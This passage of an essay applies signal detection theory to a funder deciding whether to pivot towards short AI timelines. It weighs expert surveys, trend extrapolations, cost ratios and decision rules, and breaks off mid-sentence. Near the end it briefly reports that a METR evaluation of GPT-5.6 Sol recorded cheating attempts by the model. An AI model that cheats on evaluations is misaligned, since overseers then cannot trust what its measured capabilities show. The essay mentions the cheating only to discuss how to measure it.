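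Turning the answers into one curve also takes judgement. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each set of three and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers give S probabilities of 5, 10 and 60 per cent. The mean is 25 per cent and the median is 10 per cent, and the choice between them decides whether the funder in the running example pivots.

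The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Its survey from April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

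Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives the experts a probability of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Their probability for the end of 2029 must be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent. But the event they forecast is harder to reach than S, because an AI system might do all AI research without matching the best tax lawyers, and a panel of several hundred people may take a while to agree.

The forecasting site Metaculus takes predictions from anyone who signs up. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question adds requirements such as assembling a complicated model car.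 Neither list includes AI research. Somebody also has to run the tests, so the date can be later than when the technology is ready.

Looser definitions cause a different problem, because respondents may count systems that already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. About a quarter also thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help. This last view sounds close to S, but METR's assessment of Anthropic, released about a month later, found that people still directed the research there.

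Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously. His dates may be sincere, but a funder can't treat a statement made partly to persuade as a calibrated probability.

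### Extrapolating trends

The AI Futures Project forecasts the events closest to S. One is the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Another is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple model for predicting when the automated coder will arrive. They take the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings,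 or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up might be as low as 1.04. In that case the remainder has to double 8.9 times, giving a date in the spring of 2030.

Two other methods, based on company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. He and his co-authors concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60 per cent partly because the model might have unnoticed faults.

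The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. It interprets METR's figures as meaning that AI now progresses 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three authors' models, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. All three now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake in either would move several dates together.

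Others find this too fast. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds since METR's report, but another sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much".

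The AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the running example's definition of S does not. Suppose a forecaster gives S a probability of 80 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25 per cent chance. The base rate is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 per cent. A funder who used 80 per cent as the base rate would be ignoring the chance of a slowdown.

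Forecasters have also moved in opposite directions over similar periods. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Part of the explanation may be that a median drifts later whenever time passes without the event. The two forecasts also depend on different evidence, because faster programming at Anthropic does not bring an AI closer to playing Montezuma's Revenge, which the Metaculus question requires.

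A single forecaster's estimates can also move both later and earlier. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. Then in November he moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Those are different milestones, but a funder who took a base rate from him would have had quite different numbers depending on the month.

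### The record of past predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date about 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong, unless AGI already exists, as 22 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews poll think.

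Anyone who pivoted because of one of those predictions raised a false alarm. The share of past alarms that were false is therefore 100 per cent, but to work out the false-alarm rate, we would also need to count the people who saw the same evidence and carried on as before. The record contains no misses, because nobody can miss human-level AI before it arrives. Until a one-time event happens, every alarm on record is false, however near the event is.

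Forecasts of smaller milestones have produced many misses recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the last 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only company leaders generally overestimated it, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

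Todd's own forecasts were better than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three had results within his stated range and the other two greatly underestimated progress. Of his less formal forecasts from March 2025, about three were on track and three or four underestimated progress. If we count an underestimate as a miss, he missed nearly half the time and raised no clear false alarms.

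The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 did worse on mathematics. Its median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, twelve years after its date for machines that do every task better than people. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.

These errors may not justify moving every forecast earlier, because the rate of misses may not carry over to S. Most of the milestones Todd scored depend on the same trend, which sped up after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Test scores and revenue are also easier to extrapolate than the date when the last human researcher becomes unnecessary. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

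Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a chance of about 6 per cent under its own definition of powerful AI. If the forecast fails, it will be another false alarm, but a system that arrived in 2028 would still make S true.

### Broad timelines and the reply

Ord treats the disagreement about timelines as evidence. Well-informed people have argued for years and still differ by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that they see the matter more clearly than most of these people. Ord also points out that forecasters known for short timelines are less certain than their reputations suggest. In the forecast he discusses, which predates the November update, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028. But Kokotajlo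 gave it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then, and more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2050.

Ord concludes that almost everyone should have broad timelines, with probability spread over decades. His own distribution gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within three years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century, which puts the probability by the end of 2029 at around 13 per cent. Under broad timelines, work tailored to today's conditions loses much of its value, because the leading companies, the technology and the government in Washington may be different by 2035. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily.

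A commenter on the essay accepts much of this but still thinks most people should work on short timelines. Like Delaney, the commenter argues that few people work on the problem now and that the near future is easier to plan for. The commenter also expects short timelines to be more dangerous, and thinks most work achieves more when the danger is greater. They give full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Counted from spring 2026, that implies about 37 per cent by the end of 2029.

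Part of the gap between 13 and 37 per cent is a matter of definition, because Ord's transformative AI would probably come some time after full automation of AI research. The rest is disagreement about probability. A pivot is worthwhile at 37 per cent if a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 13 per cent if it is more than 6.7 times as bad. In the running example a miss is 4 times as bad, so the funder would pivot at the commenter's 37 per cent and keep the ten-year projects at Ord's 13 per cent.

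The commenter's points about neglect and danger are arguments for a higher cost ratio. Someone could accept Ord's 13 per cent, set the ratio at 8 because of them, and pivot anyway. The ratio would fall if much of the work should aim at making a good future better and such work achieves more on long timelines, which the commenter calls the most sympathetic counterargument.

The commenter also usually publishes a probability close to what they would believe without deferring to other people. Their median is somewhat later once they take other people's views into account. Publishing the more independent probability helps a funder who wants to average several forecasts, because the average counts some opinions more than once if forecasters have already adjusted towards one another. Kokotajlo, for example, partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in estimating a five-month doubling time.

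### What the spread does to the threshold

The next table shows how much the base rate matters when the cost ratio is 4 and d′ is 1.

| Base rate of S | β* | Criterion x* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.06 | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.89 | 97% | 81% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would be near the top row and the AI Futures Project below the bottom one, even after allowing for a slowdown. A funder who starts at 5 per cent should pivot only on evidence at least 4.75 times as probable in S as in N, and would see evidence that strong in only one in seven S worlds. A funder who starts at 50 per cent should pivot unless the evidence is at least four times as probable in N as in S. With evidence of this quality, the choice of forecaster will usually determine whether a funder pivots, regardless of any new evidence.

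The evidence in these rows has to be later than the forecast. A published forecast already includes what its author knew at the time, so a funder who adds the same news counts it twice. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, so anyone who borrows a base rate from those forecasts has already used it. If that base rate were 60 per cent and the funder counted the assessment again with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability would rise to 82 per cent, and a funder with an expensive pivot and a threshold of 70 per cent would pivot by mistake.

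The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the assessment, so a funder who takes the base rate from the survey should still update on the assessment. A base rate of 5 per cent with a likelihood ratio of 3 becomes 14 per cent, which is still below the running example's threshold. Other news since May raises the probability only to the extent that it is more probable in S than in N, given what the panel already expected. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Some panellists had probably seen that result before they answered and others had not, so the funder can't be sure which evidence the median already reflects, even with an exact closing date.

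## Setting a threshold when costs and base rates are uncertain

One can argue for a cost ratio below 3 or in the hundreds, and published base rates for short timelines run from about 1 per cent to well over 50. A funder who has to choose anyway will probably put at least one wrong number into the formula for β*. We can calculate the resulting loss in the running example, where the true cost ratio is 4, the true base rate is 20 per cent and d′ is 1, by setting the criterion with the wrong number and then applying the true costs.

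| What the funder assumes | Criterion | Expected cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true numbers | 0.50 | 0.49 | None |
| Cost ratio of 5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Cost ratio of 2 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Cost ratio of 8 | −0.19 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Cost ratio of 10 | −0.42 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Cost ratio of 1 | 1.89 | 0.67 | 36% |
| Base rate of 50% | −0.89 | 0.67 | 36% |
| Base rate of 5% | 2.06 | 0.70 | 42% |
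| Always or never pivots | None | 0.80 | 62% |

Small errors cost almost nothing. As with a biased forecast, the loss grows faster than the error, roughly with its square.

Errors in the base rate and the cost ratio can also cancel, since the decision depends only on β*. A funder who believes the base rate is 10 per cent and the cost ratio is 9 gets a β* of 1, which is the correct value. But a funder who believes the base rate is 5 per cent and the cost ratio is 1 will practically never pivot.

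### Flat optima

Psychologists and decision analysts have repeatedly found that the best decision rule often does little better than similar rules. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) discuss this problem in experiments that pay people for correct answers to encourage them to use the best threshold. In one example, every probability is equally likely to come up and the best threshold is 50 per cent, but a person can use any threshold between 25 and 75 per cent and lose only about 8 per cent of the expected winnings. The payments therefore give people little incentive to use the best threshold.

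This is a problem for an experimenter, but it helps a funder who can't estimate the costs precisely. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) makes the optimistic argument that when many rules do about equally well, people can choose the one that is easiest to build and use.

How flat an optimum looks depends on the baseline for the percentages. The 8 per cent is a share of total winnings, whereas the table above gives increases in the shortfall from perfect foresight. With the project values used earlier to derive the costs, the best rule reduces risk by an average of 2.91 hundredths of a percentage point, and always pivoting reduces it by 2.60. Always pivoting therefore has a 62 per cent larger shortfall than the best rule, which is equivalent to 11 per cent less risk reduction.

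Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest comparing the loss with what someone would lose by ignoring the evidence. In their example, a person who tosses a coin loses a third of the winnings, so the 8 per cent loss is a quarter of the most a careless person could lose. In the running example, the evidence saves 0.31, and assuming a cost ratio of 1 reduces that saving by 0.18, or nearly 60 per cent.

They also found that a wrong threshold does the most harm when the task is moderately difficult. Few readings fall near the threshold when the evidence is very good, and very poor evidence is of little use even with the right threshold. In the running example, mistaking a cost ratio of 4 for 10 adds 0.01 to the expected cost when d′ is 3, 0.10 when it is 1, 0.13 when it is 0.5 and 0.08 when it is 0.25.

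That is awkward for timelines, because the small model of doubling rates gave a d′ of about 0.5 for an uncertain measurement of the trend. At that value the evidence saves only 0.16 in total, and using the wrong cost ratio loses four-fifths of it. In absolute terms, the loss from a misplaced threshold is largest at about the quality of evidence that a funder is likely to have.

### A test on spending schedules

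In 2022 Cook asked much the same question about the spending model he had built with Corlouer, namely how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong timeline. One of his two timeline models was short, with a median of 2027 and a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. The other, taken from Metaculus, had a median of 2039 and a 25 per cent chance by 2030. He found the best spending schedule for each and then scored both schedules under both models. The scores are discounted probabilities that AGI goes well, for a problem of medium difficulty.

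| | Short model true | Medium model true |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

This is a full payoff matrix, including the cost of a false alarm, which Cook and Corlouer's original results left out. A miss costs 0.035 and a false alarm costs 0.045, so the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is about 0.8. A funder who must choose one of these two schedules should follow the fast one only if the short model is more than 56 per cent likely. In another version Cook tried, where a community divides its effort between building up capacity and using it, the ratio is 0.3 and the threshold is 77 per cent.

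Both ratios are far below the running example's 4. One reason is probably the model's assumption that unspent money grows quickly, which makes early spending expensive. Another is that the medium model already includes a fair chance of early AGI, so its schedule is a partial hedge and a miss does less harm. Cook guessed the inputs and had less confidence in these results than in the earlier ones. They still show that a ratio above 1 is not a safe assumption.

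Correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines raises the score by 20 per cent, and correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines raises it by 35 per cent. Cook's summary gives 40 per cent for medium and 20 per cent for short, but his worked figures and his analysis both support a larger gain from correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines.

Cook found that changing the probability of the short model by less than about 10 points made little or no difference, especially for someone who started near 50 per cent. Cook's funder can respond to a small change in belief by spending slightly more or less, so failing to respond is only a small mistake. The funder in the running example can only act or not act. A forecast that moves from 25 to 35 per cent changes nothing, because both figures are above the 20 per cent threshold. A forecast that moves from 15 to 25 per cent crosses it, and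 a funder who still does not act at 25 per cent has an expected loss of 1.00 instead of 0.75. Cook's result is therefore more reassuring for decisions about how much to spend than for decisions about whether to act.

He also thought that the AI safety community was then spending less than even the medium timelines justified. If so, spending should have increased under both models, and the disagreement between them mattered less than it seemed.

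### Break-even cost ratios

A funder who cannot specify the cost ratio can work out how large it would have to be to justify pivoting. Pivoting is worthwhile when the ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, the odds against S given the evidence. The next table gives this break-even ratio for a reading of 1, which is 1.65 times as probable in S as in N.

| Base rate | Probability of S after the reading | Break-even cost ratio |
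|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 11.5 |
| 10% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 20% | 29% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 41% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.6 |

A funder who thinks the base rate is between 10 and 30 per cent and the cost ratio is between 6 and 10 should pivot, and doesn't need more precise estimates. If the ratio could be anything from 2 to 8, the answer depends on the exact inputs. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the funder needs to work out whether a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 that followed from MacAskill's and Taylor's figures are just above that threshold, and Cook's are well below it.

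The method is most useful when one of the two costs is easier to estimate than the other. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of acting early on AI, such as requiring extra safeguards after a worrying test, are often linear and additive, and that cost-benefit analysis can therefore favour precaution in some cases. A funder could then estimate the cost of a false alarm carefully and ask only whether a miss is plausibly 2.4 times worse. The assumption of linear, additive costs fits extra model testing well, but it fits cancelled scholarships less well because they are hard to restart.

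### Minimax regret

Minimax regret doesn't require a base rate. The funder finds the largest loss each choice could bring and picks the choice where it is smallest. With no evidence, pivoting could lose at most 1 and keeping the ten-year projects could lose up to 4, so the funder pivots.

With evidence, the funder picks a criterion instead. The average loss in S is 4 times the miss rate, and the average loss in N is the false-alarm rate. Raising the criterion increases the loss in S and reduces the loss in N, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

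```
4 × miss rate  =  1 × false-alarm rate
```

At a criterion of −0.10, the miss rate is 13.5 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 54 per cent, so the expected cost is 0.54 whatever the base rate. If the base rate is 20 per cent, that is about 10 per cent more than the expected cost of the best rule, a modest increase for a rule that doesn't require knowing the base rate.

However, the minimax regret criterion of −0.10 is also the best criterion for a base rate of 31 per cent, so a funder who uses it acts as if S had that probability. This is a poor choice for someone who has good reason to think S is unlikely. At a base rate of 5 per cent, minimax regret has an expected cost of 0.54, compared with 0.19 for the best rule. The funder also still needs the cost ratio, which is often harder to get than the base rate.

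### A ceiling on false alarms

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then finding the rule that catches the most real cases within that limit. They proved that the best such rule is to say yes whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some number. Their rule therefore lies on the same ROC curve as the others, but the false-alarm limit determines its position on the curve, without using costs or base rates.

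With a 5 per cent ceiling on the false-alarm rate, the criterion in the running example is 1.64. The funder catches only 26 per cent of S cases, and the expected cost is 0.63, which is 28 per cent above the minimum. That criterion would be the best one if a miss were only about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so a funder who adopts the ceiling because it sounds neutral is implicitly assuming that ratio.

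The ceiling also promises less than it seems to, because 44 per cent of the pivots would still be false alarms.

Neyman and Pearson knew that setting the ceiling on false alarms involved a judgement about consequences, and wrote that "determining just how the balance should be struck, must be left to the investigator". According to Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a Lancaster University working paper, Neyman had by 1950 come to treat false alarms as the more important error to avoid, and 5 per cent became a convention. This was partly because the statistician Ronald Fisher's widely used tables listed only selected levels, with 5 per cent prominent among them. A scholarship programme has no particular reason to use 5 per cent as its ceiling.

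### Stated preferences and financial crises

Economists who try to predict financial crises have the funder's problem in a milder form. They want to warn governments early enough to act, but a false alarm can lead to needless restrictions on lending. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart's 1999 study of 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries became a model for later work. They tracked economic indicators one at a time and counted a warning whenever one crossed a threshold.

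One way to choose the threshold is to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, which *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* defines as the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. In the running example, the ratio is 0.45 at a criterion of 0.5, 0.16 at 1.89 and 0.06 at 3, but a funder with a criterion of 3 misses 98 per cent of S cases. Anyone who minimises the ratio will keep raising the criterion until there are no warnings left. This is a corner solution, in which the rule gives the same answer whatever the evidence shows. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) note in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that this method misses a large share of crises when crises are rare.

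Later researchers asked policymakers to state how much they mind each error. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real time' early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, used data from 18 OECD countries between 1970 and 2007 to find out which indicators best predicted booms that ended in serious economic damage. They ranked the indicators with a loss function, a formula that adds up the two kinds of error according to the policymaker's preferences. If w is the weight on missed crises, it is

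```
loss  =  w × miss rate  +  (1 − w) × false-alarm rate
```

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, argued that the base rate belongs in the formula:

```
loss  =  w × base rate × miss rate  +  (1 − w) × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate
```

Someone who states a weight without knowing which formula it will go into may get a very different threshold from the one they intended. A cost ratio of 4 means a weight of 0.8. In Sarlin's formula, that weight gives a criterion of 0.5, and the funder pivots in 31 per cent of N cases. In Alessi and Detken's formula, it gives a criterion of −0.89, and the funder pivots in 81 per cent of N cases, because the formula leaves out the base rate, which has the same effect as setting it at 50 per cent.

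In their 2014 comment on Sarlin's paper, Alessi and Detken replied that his version is hard to use and that its results are sensitive to small changes in the weight. They have a point. If the base rate is 5 per cent and d′ is 1, raising the weight from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly triples the false-alarm rate, from 11 to 31 per cent. But it also raises the cost ratio from 9 to 19, so it is a larger change in preference than it looks. Stating the cost ratio directly avoids this problem and still accounts for the base rate.

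The usual practice was to state the weight, look back over past crises and choose whichever threshold would have produced the smallest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed that such a threshold partly fits accidents in the record, so it shifts as new data arrive and does worse on crises outside that record. They proposed setting the threshold in advance from the preference alone. Their example is a threshold of 20 per cent, which implies weights of 80 and 20 and so the same cost ratio as the running example. They tested this on simulated data and on two published models, one of currency crises and one of systemic financial crises. In 2017 they reported that the preset threshold did better on average on new data. In the journal version (Sarlin and von Schweinitz 2021), they claim only that it did as well or better.

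That helps a funder, since a preset threshold needs no past cases. But the method assumes unbiased probabilities. The economists can check theirs by comparing their forecasts with dozens of crises in many countries, while a funder has no past cases for checking forecasts of S.

Even with that record, a government that minds one error vastly more than the other does better by ignoring the indicators and always, or never, restricting credit. Alessi and Detken said their results held as long as aversion to the two errors was "not too unbalanced".

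### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto's paper centres a model of AI regulation on this last possibility. It begins with two principles whose supporters usually treat them as opposed. The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, is that lawmakers should take full account of a rule's effect on innovation. Kaivanto derives both principles from signal detection theory.

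In Kaivanto's model, a new technology is either harmful or harmless. A regulator who blocks a harmless one raises a false alarm, and a regulator who lets a harmful one spread commits a miss. If misses are much worse than false alarms, or harm is very likely before any evidence comes in, the best criterion is so low that practically any evidence would exceed it. The regulator should then give the technology a red light at once, which is the precautionary principle. If false alarms are much worse, or harm is very unlikely, the criterion is so high that practically no evidence could reach it. The regulator should then give a green light at once, which is the innovation principle. In between, the evidence can still affect the decision, and he calls this the amber, "wait-and-monitor" region.

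With bell curves, the criterion reaches an exact corner only if one of the costs is zero or infinite. Kaivanto rules out infinite costs because someone who holds them will accept no trade-off, so he lets the regulator choose a tolerance for surprise, which is the chance it will accept that the evidence lands on the unexpected side of the criterion. In his illustration, the light turns red or green when the best point on the ROC curve is within 0.004 of a corner, which keeps that chance below about 3 in 1,000.

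His illustration gives the following limits for the running example, which has a base rate of 20 per cent. "Always pivot" corresponds to red and "never pivot" to green.

| d′ | Never pivot if the cost ratio is below | Always pivot if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The amber region shrinks as the evidence gets worse. If d′ is 0, it vanishes, and the funder should always pivot when the cost ratio is above 4 and never pivot when it is below. In this model, weak evidence about timelines is a reason to base the decision on the costs and base rate, which may well favour acting. It is not in itself a reason to carry on as before, though people often argue that it is.

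Kaivanto also says that a regulator using the model must first name a specific measure, because no one can estimate the costs of a vague intention to intervene. The costs must include side effects. For example, when governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests and others warm the climate. If several measures pass the red-light test, the regulator should choose the one with the largest positive net benefit. A funder can follow most of this procedure. It could estimate a cost ratio for closing next year's scholarship round to pay for model testing, but not for "responding to short timelines" in general.

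Kaivanto argues that the model does not work for general-purpose AI systems such as the large language models behind chatbots. Careless, careful and malicious people will use these systems in an open-ended number of ways, so nobody can list the possible interventions and the costs of mistakes about them. He concludes that regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, suit particular applications of these systems but not the systems themselves.

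His reason doesn't directly apply to one funder's pivot. The funder is choosing between two portfolios, not deciding whether to let a technology spread through society. AI's effects on the labour market or fraud will be almost the same whichever portfolio the funder picks, so most of the open-ended list doesn't affect the comparison. The funder then needs a ratio, and a rough range may be enough if the break-even figure falls outside it.

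A smaller version of the difficulty remains, because the value of the three-year projects depends on whether their tests catch the dangers that general-purpose systems turn out to pose, and nobody has a full list of those either. Kaivanto also warns that even where his model works, interest groups will dispute the costs, the quality of the evidence and the tolerance for surprise. His conclusion seems too strong if it means that a funder can know nothing useful about the costs, but it is a fair warning against quoting a cost ratio to one decimal place.

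### An interior threshold does not mean waiting

"Wait and monitor" is a misleading name for the amber region, because an interior threshold means only that the funder should look at the evidence before choosing, and the funder may already have it. In the running example the criterion is 0.5, well inside the region. If the reading is 2, the probability of S is 53 per cent and the funder should pivot today, but if it is −1, the funder should keep the ten-year projects.

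Kaivanto's basic model covers a single date and two actions. It doesn't include waiting as a third action with its own cost, so it can't show that waiting is better than the other two. A sandbox is a third action, because the product is in use on a small scale while the regulator learns about it. But a funder who does nothing for a year is still paying for ten-year projects, so in S a miss is already under way.

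He does allow for learning by adding its value to the cost of a miss, because a regulator who lets a harmful technology spread loses the chance to decide later with better evidence. For the funder, a false alarm may be the harder mistake to undo. Cancelling two intakes of doctoral students in N also destroys an option, and the value of that option belongs in the cost of a false alarm, which raises the threshold.

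### Weak evidence and disagreement about costs

Suppose two funders share a base rate of 20 per cent and read the evidence the same way. One thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and will pivot above a probability of 9 per cent, while the other thinks the errors are equally bad and will pivot above 50 per cent.

If d′ is 0.25, a reading two standard deviations above the N average raises the probability of S only to 29 per cent, and a reading two below lowers it only to 13 per cent. Both figures lie between the two funders' thresholds. The first funder will pivot on all but about one reading in 5,000, and the second will in effect never pivot. Even if they agree about what every new benchmark means, they will almost always choose differently.

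Better evidence helps, though slowly. The table gives the chance that these two funders will make different choices.

| d′ | Chance that they choose differently |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |

A debate that seems to be about timelines may be about costs. One way to find out is to ask both sides what result would change their minds. If neither can name one that has a reasonable chance of occurring, more data will not settle the debate. They would do better to argue about whether the scholarships can be restarted, or how much a quick test would achieve.

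Kaivanto describes an extreme form of this. When people stop trusting the science, d′ is zero from their point of view, however good the research is. Each group then relies on its own estimate of the costs, and one demands a ban while the other demands an end to all restrictions. On his account, society can split this way even if both sides would accept trade-offs in principle. Some of the public argument about AI timelines may follow the same pattern, since people who regard every forecast from an AI company as marketing get almost no information from those forecasts.

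### Who should set the costs

Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether the people who weigh the evidence should also weigh the costs of error. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. For example, we would demand much more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

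One reply is that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. The probability threshold makes this division of labour look easy, since the forecaster supplies p and the funder supplies p*. Kaivanto takes a similar view when he calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for scientists' habit of testing everything at the 5 per cent level. He thinks nobody would need the patch if researchers reported probabilities and policymakers applied their own costs to them.

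In 2000, Heather Douglas used studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats to argue that the consequences of error matter well before anyone reaches a conclusion. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide means choosing whether to risk too many false alarms or too many misses, and that choice affects every later calculation.

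METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a case of this kind, because the estimated time horizon was more than twenty times as long if METR counted cheating attempts as successes rather than failures. A forecaster has a reason to favour the higher figure if they mainly fear missing S, and the lower if they mainly fear a false alarm. METR published all of its estimates, which leaves the choice to the reader. A forecaster who picks one without saying so passes on a probability that already includes a view about costs. A funder who then applies a threshold of 20 per cent counts the costs twice, much as a funder can count the base rate twice.

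That is a good reason for forecasters to publish probabilities unadjusted for consequences, and to say which borderline decisions would have changed them. It doesn't settle whose costs should go into the threshold. A funder who raises a false alarm loses some reputation, but the students lose their scholarships, and a miss harms almost everyone to some degree. Kaivanto argues that regulators should use the costs to society as a whole, including future generations. A private funder has no mandate to speak for society, but it can publish its cost ratio next to the forecast it relied on, so that a student, a rival funder or a government can put in a different ratio and see whether the decision changes.

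## Waiting for more evidence and changing strategy in part

So far the running example, like Kaivanto's model of regulation, has assumed one look at the evidence and one all-or-nothing choice. A real funder can wait for the next batch of results, move some of the money, or announce in advance what would lead it to move the money.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose a second reading, as good as the first and with independent errors, will arrive in a few months. Averaging the two raises d′ from 1 to √2, or 1.41, and the expected cost falls from 0.49 to 0.38. Waiting therefore lowers the expected cost by 0.11, provided the delay itself does no harm.

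But in S, quick work that starts late achieves less. Let L be the share of a timely pivot's value that the delay destroys. A timely pivot saves 4 in S, so a late one has a cost of 4L instead of 0. With two readings the funder pivots in 76 per cent of S cases, and waiting pays when

```
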